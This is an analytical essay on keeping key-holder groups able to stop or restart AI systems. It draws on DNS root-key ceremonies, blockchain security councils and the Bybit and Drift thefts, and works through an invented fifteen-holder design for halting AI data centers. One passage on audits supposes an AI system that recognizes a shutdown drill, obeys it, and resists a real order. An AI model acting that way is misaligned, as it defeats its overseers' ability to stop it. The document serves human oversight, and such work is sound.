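The most basic test is proof of possession. The organizer sends each holder a fresh random message, and the holder signs it with their share. In a multisignature scheme, anyone can check the result against that holder's public key. In a BLS threshold scheme, they can check each partial signature against a public record of the holder's share, so the test finds a faulty share without a quorum. The test message must have a format that the machine could never accept as an order, or somebody could collect the signed replies and use them as one. As with automatic licence renewals, a holder whose server signs for them should also have to join a call or confirm in person.

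How often to test depends on how long the group can tolerate an unnoticed loss. If each of seven holders has a 10% chance of being lost in a year, then just before a yearly test there is a 52% chance that at least one has been lost unnoticed. Quarterly tests cut this to 17%, and monthly tests to 6%.

Unannounced call-outs measure how quickly the group can act. They should come at random hours, including nights and public holidays, and holders should do everything they would do in an emergency except sign a real order. The organizer should record each holder's time as well as the group's, because the group's time varies a lot by chance. Under the assumptions above, a full group takes longer than 2.6 hours, the average for a group of five, in about one call-out in ten. A group that has shrunk to five is faster than the full group's average nearly a quarter of the time. A list of who answered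 a single call-out is enough to reveal two missing people, or at least to show whom to look for.

A full rehearsal sends a real order to a test system and checks that the system stops. Rehearsing with test keys doesn't prove that the holders' real keys work. If they use their real keys, the order must name the test system and include its nonce, so that nobody can replay it against the live one. The organizer should sometimes declare three holders lost on the day of the rehearsal and have the other four stop the system without them. The group also needs to rehearse restarting the system, replacing a holder and using the fallback, since it will do these things even less often than it stops the system.

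After each round of tests, the group should publish its live margin. A 4-of-7 group that wants at least a 95% chance of acting within four hours needs six working holders, a margin of two, which is another reason to start replacing people as soon as the margin falls to one. An adversary could use the published margin to see how weak the group is, but publishing it also makes it embarrassing to leave a seat empty for a year. The group can keep the names of the missing holders secret.

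### How the internet's root key works

The best public record of such a routine comes from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into computer addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that a DNS answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key signing key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates this key as part of a set of services called IANA.

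IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 key holders from the technical community. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for a facility in California and seven for one in Virginia. These officers include citizens of Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The other seven key holders hold recovery shares. None of the 21 may be directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate, or Verisign, which operates the next key in the chain.

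IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets a different threshold for each group. Using the key takes three of a facility's seven officers, while rebuilding the key that protects its backups takes five of the seven recovery holders. The officers' cards, which activate the signing device, stay in safe deposit boxes inside the facility, and each officer has a key to one box. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it. The PIN therefore gives no protection against theft, but forgetting it can't prevent a card from being used.

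Besides the officers, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires a ceremony to have an administrator, an internal witness, and, for each of two safes, a person who has the combination. Each facility must have at least two people for each of these four roles. If everyone has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, fewer than three of the seven officers can attend 0.02% of the time, but with only two people per role, at least one staff role is empty 3.9% of the time. An auditor who checked only the 3-of-7 officer rule would miss this staffing risk. The second facility and extra staff reduce it.

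Speed matters less for these ceremonies than it would for stopping an AI system. They usually take place four times a year, and each normally produces three months of signatures at least 33 days before the period those signatures cover. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an emergency ceremony is expected to take place about 48 to 72 hours after its announcement. That fits easily within 33 days, but it would be far too slow to stop an AI system that could do serious damage in an afternoon, so holders of a shutdown capability will have to sign from where they are.

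### How the root key's holders prove they still have their shares

Once a year, each recovery holder has to show that they still have their card. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, they typically send a photograph of the share with a secret phrase from IANA, which shows that the photograph is new. The photograph can't show whether the chip inside the card works. Holders travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update the card, so a dead card could go unnoticed for almost that long.

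IANA also seems to wait too long before planning to replace lost recovery shares. It says it will start planning to split the recovery key again if more than one share is lost. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two losses leave only the five shares needed, and a third leaves no quorum. The signing devices reduce this danger because they contain the recovery key, so while one still works, its operators can presumably issue new shares without the old ones. A threshold signature scheme has no such device, so its operators should start planning while they have more shares to spare.

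Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in April 2021. IANA lists his successor as serving from 2022, so the seat was empty for at least eight months. During that time, the group could lose only one more holder and still act. IANA keeps a pool of vetted replacements, now twelve people, who confirm every year that they are still available. That should make replacement quicker, though a successor still has to attend a ceremony to get a card.

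New people have taken over 14 of the 21 seats since the start of 2022, and only four of the original holders from 2010 remain. IANA often replaces officers during ordinary signing ceremonies, which saves a trip and lets witnesses watch the handover. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists two California officers replaced this way in February 2025.

### A broken lock and a pandemic

In February 2020, the group couldn't act because it couldn't open a safe, even though the officers were ready. Staff at the California facility found a fault during maintenance the day before a ceremony (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) explained that the fault blocked access to one of the safes and that IANA might move the ceremony to its replica facility in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register,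 2020). On 15 February, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) announced that the safe was open and the ceremony would start that night, 75 hours after the original time.

The delay was harmless because the new signatures weren't needed until April. But every officer's working credentials were useless while a necessary safe was shut. A shutdown scheme has the same weakness if all its orders pass through one relay or one operator's login page, and only a rehearsal of the whole path will reveal it.

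Two months later, Covid-19 kept the officers from travelling. The ceremony planned for Virginia moved to California, where a minimal staff stood in for four officers who had sent in their deposit-box keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. Domain Incite pointed out that without a ceremony, checks on DNS signatures would have started to fail in July. The group planned to produce enough signatures for nine months instead of three, through the end of March 2021.

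These changes kept the system running by weakening the holders' control over it. Staff of one organization had enough keys to meet the 3-of-7 rule, which exists to keep that organization from acting alone. With the extra signatures, a refusal by the officers to sign would have had no effect for months. IANA's policy now requires its operator to withhold such signatures until they are within 180 days of expiring, and both key operators and their executives must approve the arrangement. A shutdown scheme needs a rule like this before a crisis, with a date on which the exception ends. However, it may be unable to stockpile signatures, because Petrie's random nonces prevent this.

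Outside auditors check the root key's controls every year. IANA's audit for the period ending in November 2025 was its sixteenth in a row without exceptions, so the audit covering the year of the broken lock must have been clean too. A clean audit shows that people followed the controls, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have acted on a given day.

### Changing the root key in 2026

The root key also shows how to change a key that millions of machines trust, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates. Staff generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. On 11 October 2026 it replaced the old key, which had signed for exactly eight years. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed on 22 March. Until the revocation, the operators can postpone or reverse any stage.

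The long overlap gives resolvers, the computers that look up domain names for other computers, time to accept the new key before they depend on it. Resolvers that update automatically accept the new key only after it has appeared, signed by the old one, for 30 days. ICANN said before the change that over 95% of the resolvers reporting their status had accepted it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems.

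IANA now plans to change the key about every three years, partly so that people and software stay used to the change. It also wants to publish the next key about two years ahead so that it can be used early if something goes wrong. Designers of AI chips could do the same by building in a second public key and giving shares of the matching private key to a separate group. The chip would then survive the loss of the first quorum, but there would be another set of shares that somebody could steal.

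A long schedule doesn't prevent delays. ICANN blames the late change on the pandemic and an upgrade of its signing devices. The upgrade also made it abandon a key it had generated in 2023.

### Emergency councils on blockchains

Blockchain services have emergency groups that work much faster. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has an elected Security Council of twelve members. In an emergency, any nine of them can change the network's software without waiting for a public vote. If members took two hours on average to answer, the ninth answer would arrive after about two and a half hours.

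In April 2026, thieves took tokens worth about $290 million from KelpDAO, a service for earning rewards on ether. KelpDAO's emergency signers paused its main contracts about 46 minutes later, which blocked further attempts to take money. Some of the proceeds had reached Arbitrum, where the Security Council took about two days to move roughly 30,000 ether, worth about $70 million, out of the thieves' reach.

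The difference probably came from how much each group still had to decide and prepare, and had little to do with how quickly people answered their phones. Kelp's signers used a pause button that already existed. Arbitrum's council had to decide whether to seize somebody's funds, then prepare and check a special transaction. A group that may have to stop an AI system should therefore write and test its orders beforehand, and agree on the evidence that would justify each one. A call-out that measures only signing time misses the decision and preparation, which may take the longest.

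Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, partly automated the check that council members were still active. Its software recorded when each member had last signed something and let anyone remove a member who had not signed anything for too long. This makes a missing member hard to ignore, but it also lets an adversary remove members by blocking their messages. A shutdown scheme would be safer if the software only flagged inactive members and a quorum replaced them.

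### When the signers are deceived

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole ether worth about $1.5 billion from a Safe multisignature wallet used by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers' devices received an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet, and enough signers approved it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

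Bybit's threshold worked as designed, since the required number of people signed with real keys. But it didn't protect the money because they all relied on the same page. The auditor's table of shared causes should therefore include a column for the screen where people read an order.

Attackers can also collect approvals long before they use them. In April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. They had obtained advance approvals from two of the five members of Drift's security council, which was enough to act, and used a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction from expiring. An order to restart an AI system should therefore expire within hours as well as contain a nonce.

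Orders for a shutdown scheme can be much easier to check than financial transactions. The signing device can show a short sentence on its own screen, such as "restart system 7, request 14", and the holder can compare it with what a colleague reads out over the phone. The device should not sign anything it can't display in this form.

Drills should include false orders to find out how many holders would sign them. Under a 4-of-7 rule, if each holder has an independent 20% chance of being fooled, a false order would get enough signatures 3.3% of the time. If the holders instead review the order one at a time, and anyone who notices a problem warns the rest, it succeeds only when the first four are all fooled, which happens 0.16% of the time. Reviewing one at a time doesn't help if a single altered web page fools every holder.

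Frequent drills could make key holders easier to deceive, because people who have signed many harmless messages may stop reading them before signing. Drills should therefore reward a justified refusal as much as a quick signature.

### Tests of AI shutdown schemes

Published tests for AI have so far covered software rather than people. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system for agents built on language models. An agent halts automatically when a monitor finds that the agent's behaviour has drifted too far for too long. The system then compiles the evidence, and registered people sign a decision to let the agent resume, keep it stopped or change the monitor's baseline. The halt doesn't depend on signatures, so the signature threshold works like a threshold for resuming.

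One experiment tested a program with three simulated signers, Alice, Bob and Carol, in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. The program accepted one, two or three valid signatures when it required that many. It rejected one signature when it needed two, and two when it needed three. It also rejected a real signature from Alice combined with a forged one from Bob, and two copies of Alice's signature. All 7,000 results were as expected. This is useful evidence that the code counts signatures correctly, though running this kind of check 1,000 times adds little to running it once.

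The experiment doesn't test loss of holders. The program passes the test when it rejects Alice's lone signature, but if Bob and Carol were dead in an emergency, the same rejection would mean that nobody could restart the agent. In the two-signature scenario, Carol was registered and didn't sign, so the code evidently works without her signature. But the program generated every signature immediately, so the experiment didn't test what happens when signers are asleep or cut off from a signing device.

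Fernandez also reports that all 3,812 halts in another experiment ended in either automatic recovery or a signed decision. That experiment used a single simulated signer that was always available, and a programmed rule made the decisions. The theorem behind this result explicitly excludes unreachable signing devices, so it doesn't show that a real deployment would never get stuck.

The software's limit on the age of evidence is another reason to include response times in the test. For a single signer, the tested software accepts evidence up to 300 seconds old. A person who takes two hours on average to answer would meet that limit only 4% of the time, unless the system prepared fresh evidence when they arrived. The definition for several signers has no age check, which gives people time to gather but removes a protection against old approvals like those in the Drift theft. A limit of several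 hours, based on response times in the group's own call-outs, would be a reasonable compromise.

The paper's rule for changing signers also has a gap. The list of registered people can change only through a signed decision, so a group that has lost its quorum can't appoint anyone new. The agent then stays halted unless the designers have added a fallback rule.

A better experiment would use the same software with real people. Researchers could recruit seven holders in different countries, call them without warning over several months, include some false requests, and secretly tell some holders not to respond. They would measure the time to a decision with seven, six, five and four holders responding. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an AI system.

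SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with its rules, including the one on shutdown. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent auditors with the same access as employees to evaluate AI systems during development, according to The Indian Express. Auditors with that access could also watch a shutdown rehearsal. They would need to check that the AI system can't read the drill schedule, because a system that recognizes a drill might obey it and still resist a real order.

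### An auditor's checklist

| Evidence to ask for | Signs that operability is decaying |
|---|---|
| Each holder's latest signed test message, with its date | Replies need more reminders, or photographs have replaced signatures |
| Times for every holder in every unannounced call-out | The same few people always answer, or the last signature needed arrives later each time |
| The live margin for each month and the written alarm level | The margin reached the alarm level and nobody started a replacement, or the group now counts older tests as recent |
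| Dates on which each holder was lost, the others noticed, and a successor first signed | The gaps between these dates are growing, or the reserve list has gone unchecked |
| A report of a rehearsal with some holders declared lost | Every rehearsal was announced and used the full group |
| Results of false orders sent during drills | More holders sign them, or the group has stopped sending them |
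| A list of the staff, safes, networks and screens that every order depends on | One item has no substitute, or nobody has tried the substitute |
| All current exceptions, such as proxies, stored signatures and automatic signing | An exception has outlasted the emergency that justified it |
| Logs showing that the machine stopped and restarted on a quorum's order | The machine's software or location has changed since the last test |

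Besides checking documents, an auditor should choose the hour of one call-out, tell nobody in advance, and name the holders who must stay silent. If the remaining holders can't stop the test system before the deadline, the scheme fails the audit, even if its paperwork is complete.

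## A worked design: fifteen holders, nine of them lost

In this invented case, an international body can stop a group of AI data centers. It has 15 key holders, three in each of five regions, A to E. Any five holders can order a stop, and any eleven can order the data centers to resume. Stop and resume orders use separate threshold signature keys.

Nobody has set up such a body, though some proposals resemble it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition of states that would halt work on the most dangerous AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that in some proposals states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but that how to relax the limits later has received little attention. National law has the same gap. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance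 instruments and found that seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and that none fully explains when operation may resume. The invented charter therefore requires an order to resume to name the fault that led to the stop and the evidence that someone has repaired it.

The invented body has four more requirements:

1. The holders can still order a stop after losing any three regions.
2. No single region can stop or resume anything alone.
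3. If each share has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance of a wrongful stop is at most 0.1%.
4. The holders who ordered a stop have a joint veto over resuming.

The holders can also stop each data center separately, since Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage.

### Checking the invented design

The fourth requirement holds because 5 + 11 is 16, one more than the number of holders. That is the smallest overlap that lets the five who ordered a stop veto a restart, so if one of the five is compromised, that holder and the other ten could restart.

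ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has an equally narrow overlap. According to ZK Nation's *Schedule 3*, three of its eight security council members can freeze the network for 12 hours, and six can unfreeze it. The council used to have twelve members, with three needed for a short freeze and nine to unfreeze, so two groups with no member in common could give contradictory orders. When ZK Nation proposed cutting the council to eight, it lowered the other thresholds but kept the short freeze at three so that a minimum number of people would always have to take part. This guaranteed that the two groups would share at least one member, apparently as a side effect.

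In this hypothetical design, the remaining holders can still stop the data centers after ten holders are lost, and can still resume them after four are lost. Five compromised holders could stop the data centers wrongly, but the chance of this is 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,600, so the design also meets the third requirement.

These counts assume that the three holders in each region decide separately. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would push their representatives to vote as a bloc. If each region votes together, two regions can stop the data centers, and four must agree to restart them.

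The earlier example of regional events can be used to roughly estimate the yearly risk. Each region has a 5% chance per year of an event that removes all its holders, and each holder's total yearly risk of being lost is 10%. If the body replaces lost holders only at the end of each year, it loses its stopping quorum in 0.007% of years and its resuming quorum in 4.9%.

### Three regions lost in nine days

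On day 0 of the invented disaster, all fifteen holders answer the weekly roll call. On day 2, an earthquake in region A kills its three holders. On day 4, a new government in region B jails the three holders there. On day 9, a war cuts off the three in region C. None of the nine can take part again for at least a year.

The six remaining holders can still order a stop, with one to spare, but they are five short of a quorum to resume. If each takes two hours on average to answer, the fifth answer now arrives after about 2.9 hours instead of 47 minutes, and they miss a four-hour deadline 19% of the time. Two refusals are now enough to block a stop, down from eleven before the disaster.

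A wrongful stop has also become more likely, because nobody is guarding the nine lost shares. If each lost share has a 20% chance of reaching an adversary, and each survivor's share still has a 5% chance, the adversary has a 4.4% chance of getting at least five shares, about seventy times what it was before the losses.

The six survivors can reshare the stop key, which takes five holders, but not the resume key, which takes eleven. However, the nine missing holders can't erase their old shares of the stop key, so any five of those shares will still work.

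### What the six invented survivors can do

With no fallback, the survivors can still stop the data centers, but nobody can restart them afterward. Losing the resume quorum therefore weakens the stop as well, because stopping becomes a much harder decision. Before the disaster, the holders could act on doubtful evidence and reverse the order a few days later. Now a false alarm would close the data centers permanently, and two survivors who refuse to risk that are enough to block the order.

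ZKsync avoids this problem with temporary freezes, much like Lido's pauses. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2024), anyone could unfreeze the network once the freeze period ended. Like Lido's rule, this would be dangerous if an AI system were out of control.

A stop-only fallback adds almost nothing here. Suppose it lets any three responding holders order a stop after 30 days in which fewer than five answer the roll call. Six still answer, so the rule doesn't take effect. It would matter only if two more holders disappeared, and it wouldn't help anyone restart the data centers.

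A delayed fallback that lets the survivors appoint new holders is more useful:

1. On day 30, if no roll call since day 0 has had eleven answers, any five holders who answered the latest one can publish a list of people for the empty seats.
2. For the next 30 days, any four of the original holders can cancel the list.
3. On day 60, the new group of fifteen creates a new resume key, and the data centers accept it in place of the old one.

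The hardware for this is plausible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips that require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. One kind changes how the chip accepts later updates, and installing the new resume key would be an update of that kind.

Canceling takes four objections because region B's new government controls three holders and could otherwise block the list by itself. The 30 days give holders in region C a chance to reach a working device. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) similarly notes that a bitcoin owner may have to travel to each signing device, so a longer time lock makes the fallback more reliable. Its design also requires an authenticated message to each signer first, so that a dishonest coordinator can't trick them. The six survivors should likewise confirm the list with each other by voice before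 signing it.

The new group still needs eleven signatures to restart the data centers. The six survivors and five of their appointees would be enough, so whoever chooses the nine new holders may in practice decide whether to restart. The charter should therefore limit each region to three seats and require new holders to come from a reserve list the full group approved before the disaster.

This fallback also lets a thief with five stolen shares gain the power to resume, which normally requires eleven shares. Before the disaster, the thief would have to silence seven of the other ten holders for two months, leaving three who could object. After the disaster, a thief who has found five of the nine lost cards needs to silence only three of the six survivors. A video call during each roll call would make it harder for a thief to answer with a dead person's card.

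*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) models an owner who chooses a threshold to minimize losses from theft and from being locked out. In the model, lowering the threshold over time brings no benefit if the owner gradually loses keys while a thief's chances stay the same. This result doesn't count against the fallback, because the model reduces the owner's chance of access by the same proportion at every threshold. In the invented case, nine losses reduce the chance of gathering eleven holders to zero but leave a good chance of gathering five. The paper also finds that the threshold should rise when a thief's chances grow faster than the owner's shrink, which seems relevant here. With nine cards unguarded, installing a new key with a threshold of eleven is safer than letting five holders use the old power indefinitely.

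The body could instead hand the resume power to outsiders. Under Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026), a designated fallback owner can challenge a group to prove that it still has a quorum. If the group doesn't reply in time, the fallback owner takes sole control and is supposed to appoint a functioning group. This would work even if all fifteen holders were dead. However, a reply requires eleven holders, so any five could force the handover by refusing to take part. Optimism wants honest members to be able to do this when others are obstructing them, but five dishonest members could do it too. The method is also unsuitable for the stop key, because five malicious holders could answer every challenge themselves.

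An earlier plan from Optimism would have removed every signer on its council once only seven were left, and made the Optimism Foundation the sole signer. In the invented case, the same rule would remove six people who can still stop the data centers.

Whoever takes over should probably restart one data center at a time. Perez points out that after the US government's order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, ending on 1 July, once it had trained a filter to block the known way around their safeguards. That took 19 days with nobody missing, so 60 days is slow but not unreasonable for a group that has lost nine members.

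### The same nine days with a weekly licence

Now suppose the invented data centers need a licence to run, and eleven holders must renew it every week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes expiring licences as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies.

The holders renew the licence on day 0. The earthquake on day 2 leaves twelve holders, one more than renewal requires. The arrests on day 4 leave nine, which is too few to renew. The licence therefore expires on day 7 and every data center stops, even if all nine holders want them to keep running. The war on day 9 makes no immediate difference, because the data centers are already off.

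In this design, the absence of any five holders causes a stop, so on the yearly figures above, the invented body would cause an unwanted stop about once every twenty years. Smaller companies might suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models, according to Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security, quoted by ITPro.

The internet's root key came close to this in 2020. ICANN's board warned of a high risk of widespread outages if too few people could meet to produce new signatures (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). ICANN could let staff stand in for absent officers, but a chip that checks for eleven valid signatures doesn't allow that kind of substitution.

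Without a fallback, the data centers stay stopped permanently. A fallback that can only order a stop is useless here because they have already stopped. The appointment rule lets a new group sign a licence on day 60, after 53 days of outage. If the public key is built into the chips' circuits, as in Petrie's chips, they need a second built-in key to accept the new group's signature.

The designers could avoid the outage by letting any six holders extend the old licence. But then stopping the data centers would take ten refusals instead of five, so the designers would also need a separate stop command.

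The table compares the versions of the invented case. "Takeover" means that a thief uses the fallback to appoint accomplices.

| Version | Losses tolerated | Compromises tolerated | Delay | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command, no fallback | Stopping: 10. Resuming: 4 | Wrongful stop: 4. Wrongful restart: 10, or none if ten others want to restart | None for a stop | After five losses, any stop is permanent |
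| Stop command, stop-only fallback | Stopping: 12. Resuming: 4 | As above, but only 2 for a wrongful stop once the fallback opens | 30 days after the 11th loss | Any stop is still permanent after five losses |
| Stop command, new holders after a delay | Stopping: 10. Resuming: 10 | Wrongful stop: 4. Takeover: 4, if the thief can silence enough others | 60 days before a restart | Five shares can be enough to take over |
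| Run permission, no fallback | Running: 4 | Forced running: 10 | Stops within 7 days | The data centers never restart |
| Run permission, new holders after a delay | Running: 4. Restarting: 10 | Takeover: 4, if the thief can silence enough others | 60 days, 53 of them without service | Users lose the service during the disaster |

### Changing one choice at a time

The next table again covers the stop command without a fallback. It gives the percentage chance of losing each quorum within a year, with the same three regional events applied in the last column.

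| Change to the invented design | No quorum to stop | No quorum to resume | Powers left after the three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007% | 4.9% | Stop only |
| 6 to resume, still 5 to stop | 0.007% | 0.04% | Both |
| 9 to resume, 7 to stop | 0.14% | 1.0% | Neither |
| Three regions of five holders | 0.18% | 14% | Neither |
| Fifteen regions of one holder | Under 0.001% | 1.3% | Both |
| Losses replaced every three months | Under 0.001% | 0.9% | Stop only |

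Lowering the resume threshold to six gives the best figure for resuming, but it removes the veto, because if five holders stopped a dangerous system, the other ten could restart it at once. Optimism's *Security Council Safe* describes a gentler version, in which the threshold falls as the group removes inactive members. Keeping roughly the same ratio here would turn 11-of-15 into 5-of-6. The survivors could then resume, but an adversary who silences nine people would need only five signatures instead of eleven.

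Keeping the veto means raising the stop threshold whenever the resume threshold falls. With s + r fixed at 16, the numbers of lost holders that stopping and resuming can each withstand always add up to 14. For both powers to survive nine losses, that sum would have to be at least 18, so no choice of thresholds is enough. Meeting that requirement would take at least 19 holders, with a threshold of ten for each power.

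A high stop threshold would have left the six remaining holders unable to stop anything. Lewellen, who co-wrote advice for blockchain security councils, gives a simple majority as an example of a threshold for pausing. In this invented body of fifteen, that means eight holders.

Spreading the holders over more regions helps most in this case. With one holder in each of fifteen regions, the three events would remove three people instead of nine, and the other twelve could both stop and resume. No other change in the table achieves that without giving up the veto. However, there would be fifteen places to protect instead of five. Davies (2020), in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, weighs the same choice for the root key's facilities. More sites cost more and give attackers more targets, and each site sits idle for longer, which makes secret tampering or decay easier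 to miss. Fifteen regions might also be less independent than they look, since one war can cover several.

Replacing lost holders every three months is much cheaper than using fifteen regions, and in an ordinary year it works slightly better. If the three events had come four months apart, the group would have refilled its seats each time and never fallen below twelve. Quarterly replacement doesn't help when all three events come within nine days. A crisis can also interrupt replacement, as in April 2020, when Davies and his colleagues postponed replacing root key holders to keep their ceremony short. Using both measures would cut the yearly chance of losing the resume quorum to about 0.01%, if the regions are independent.
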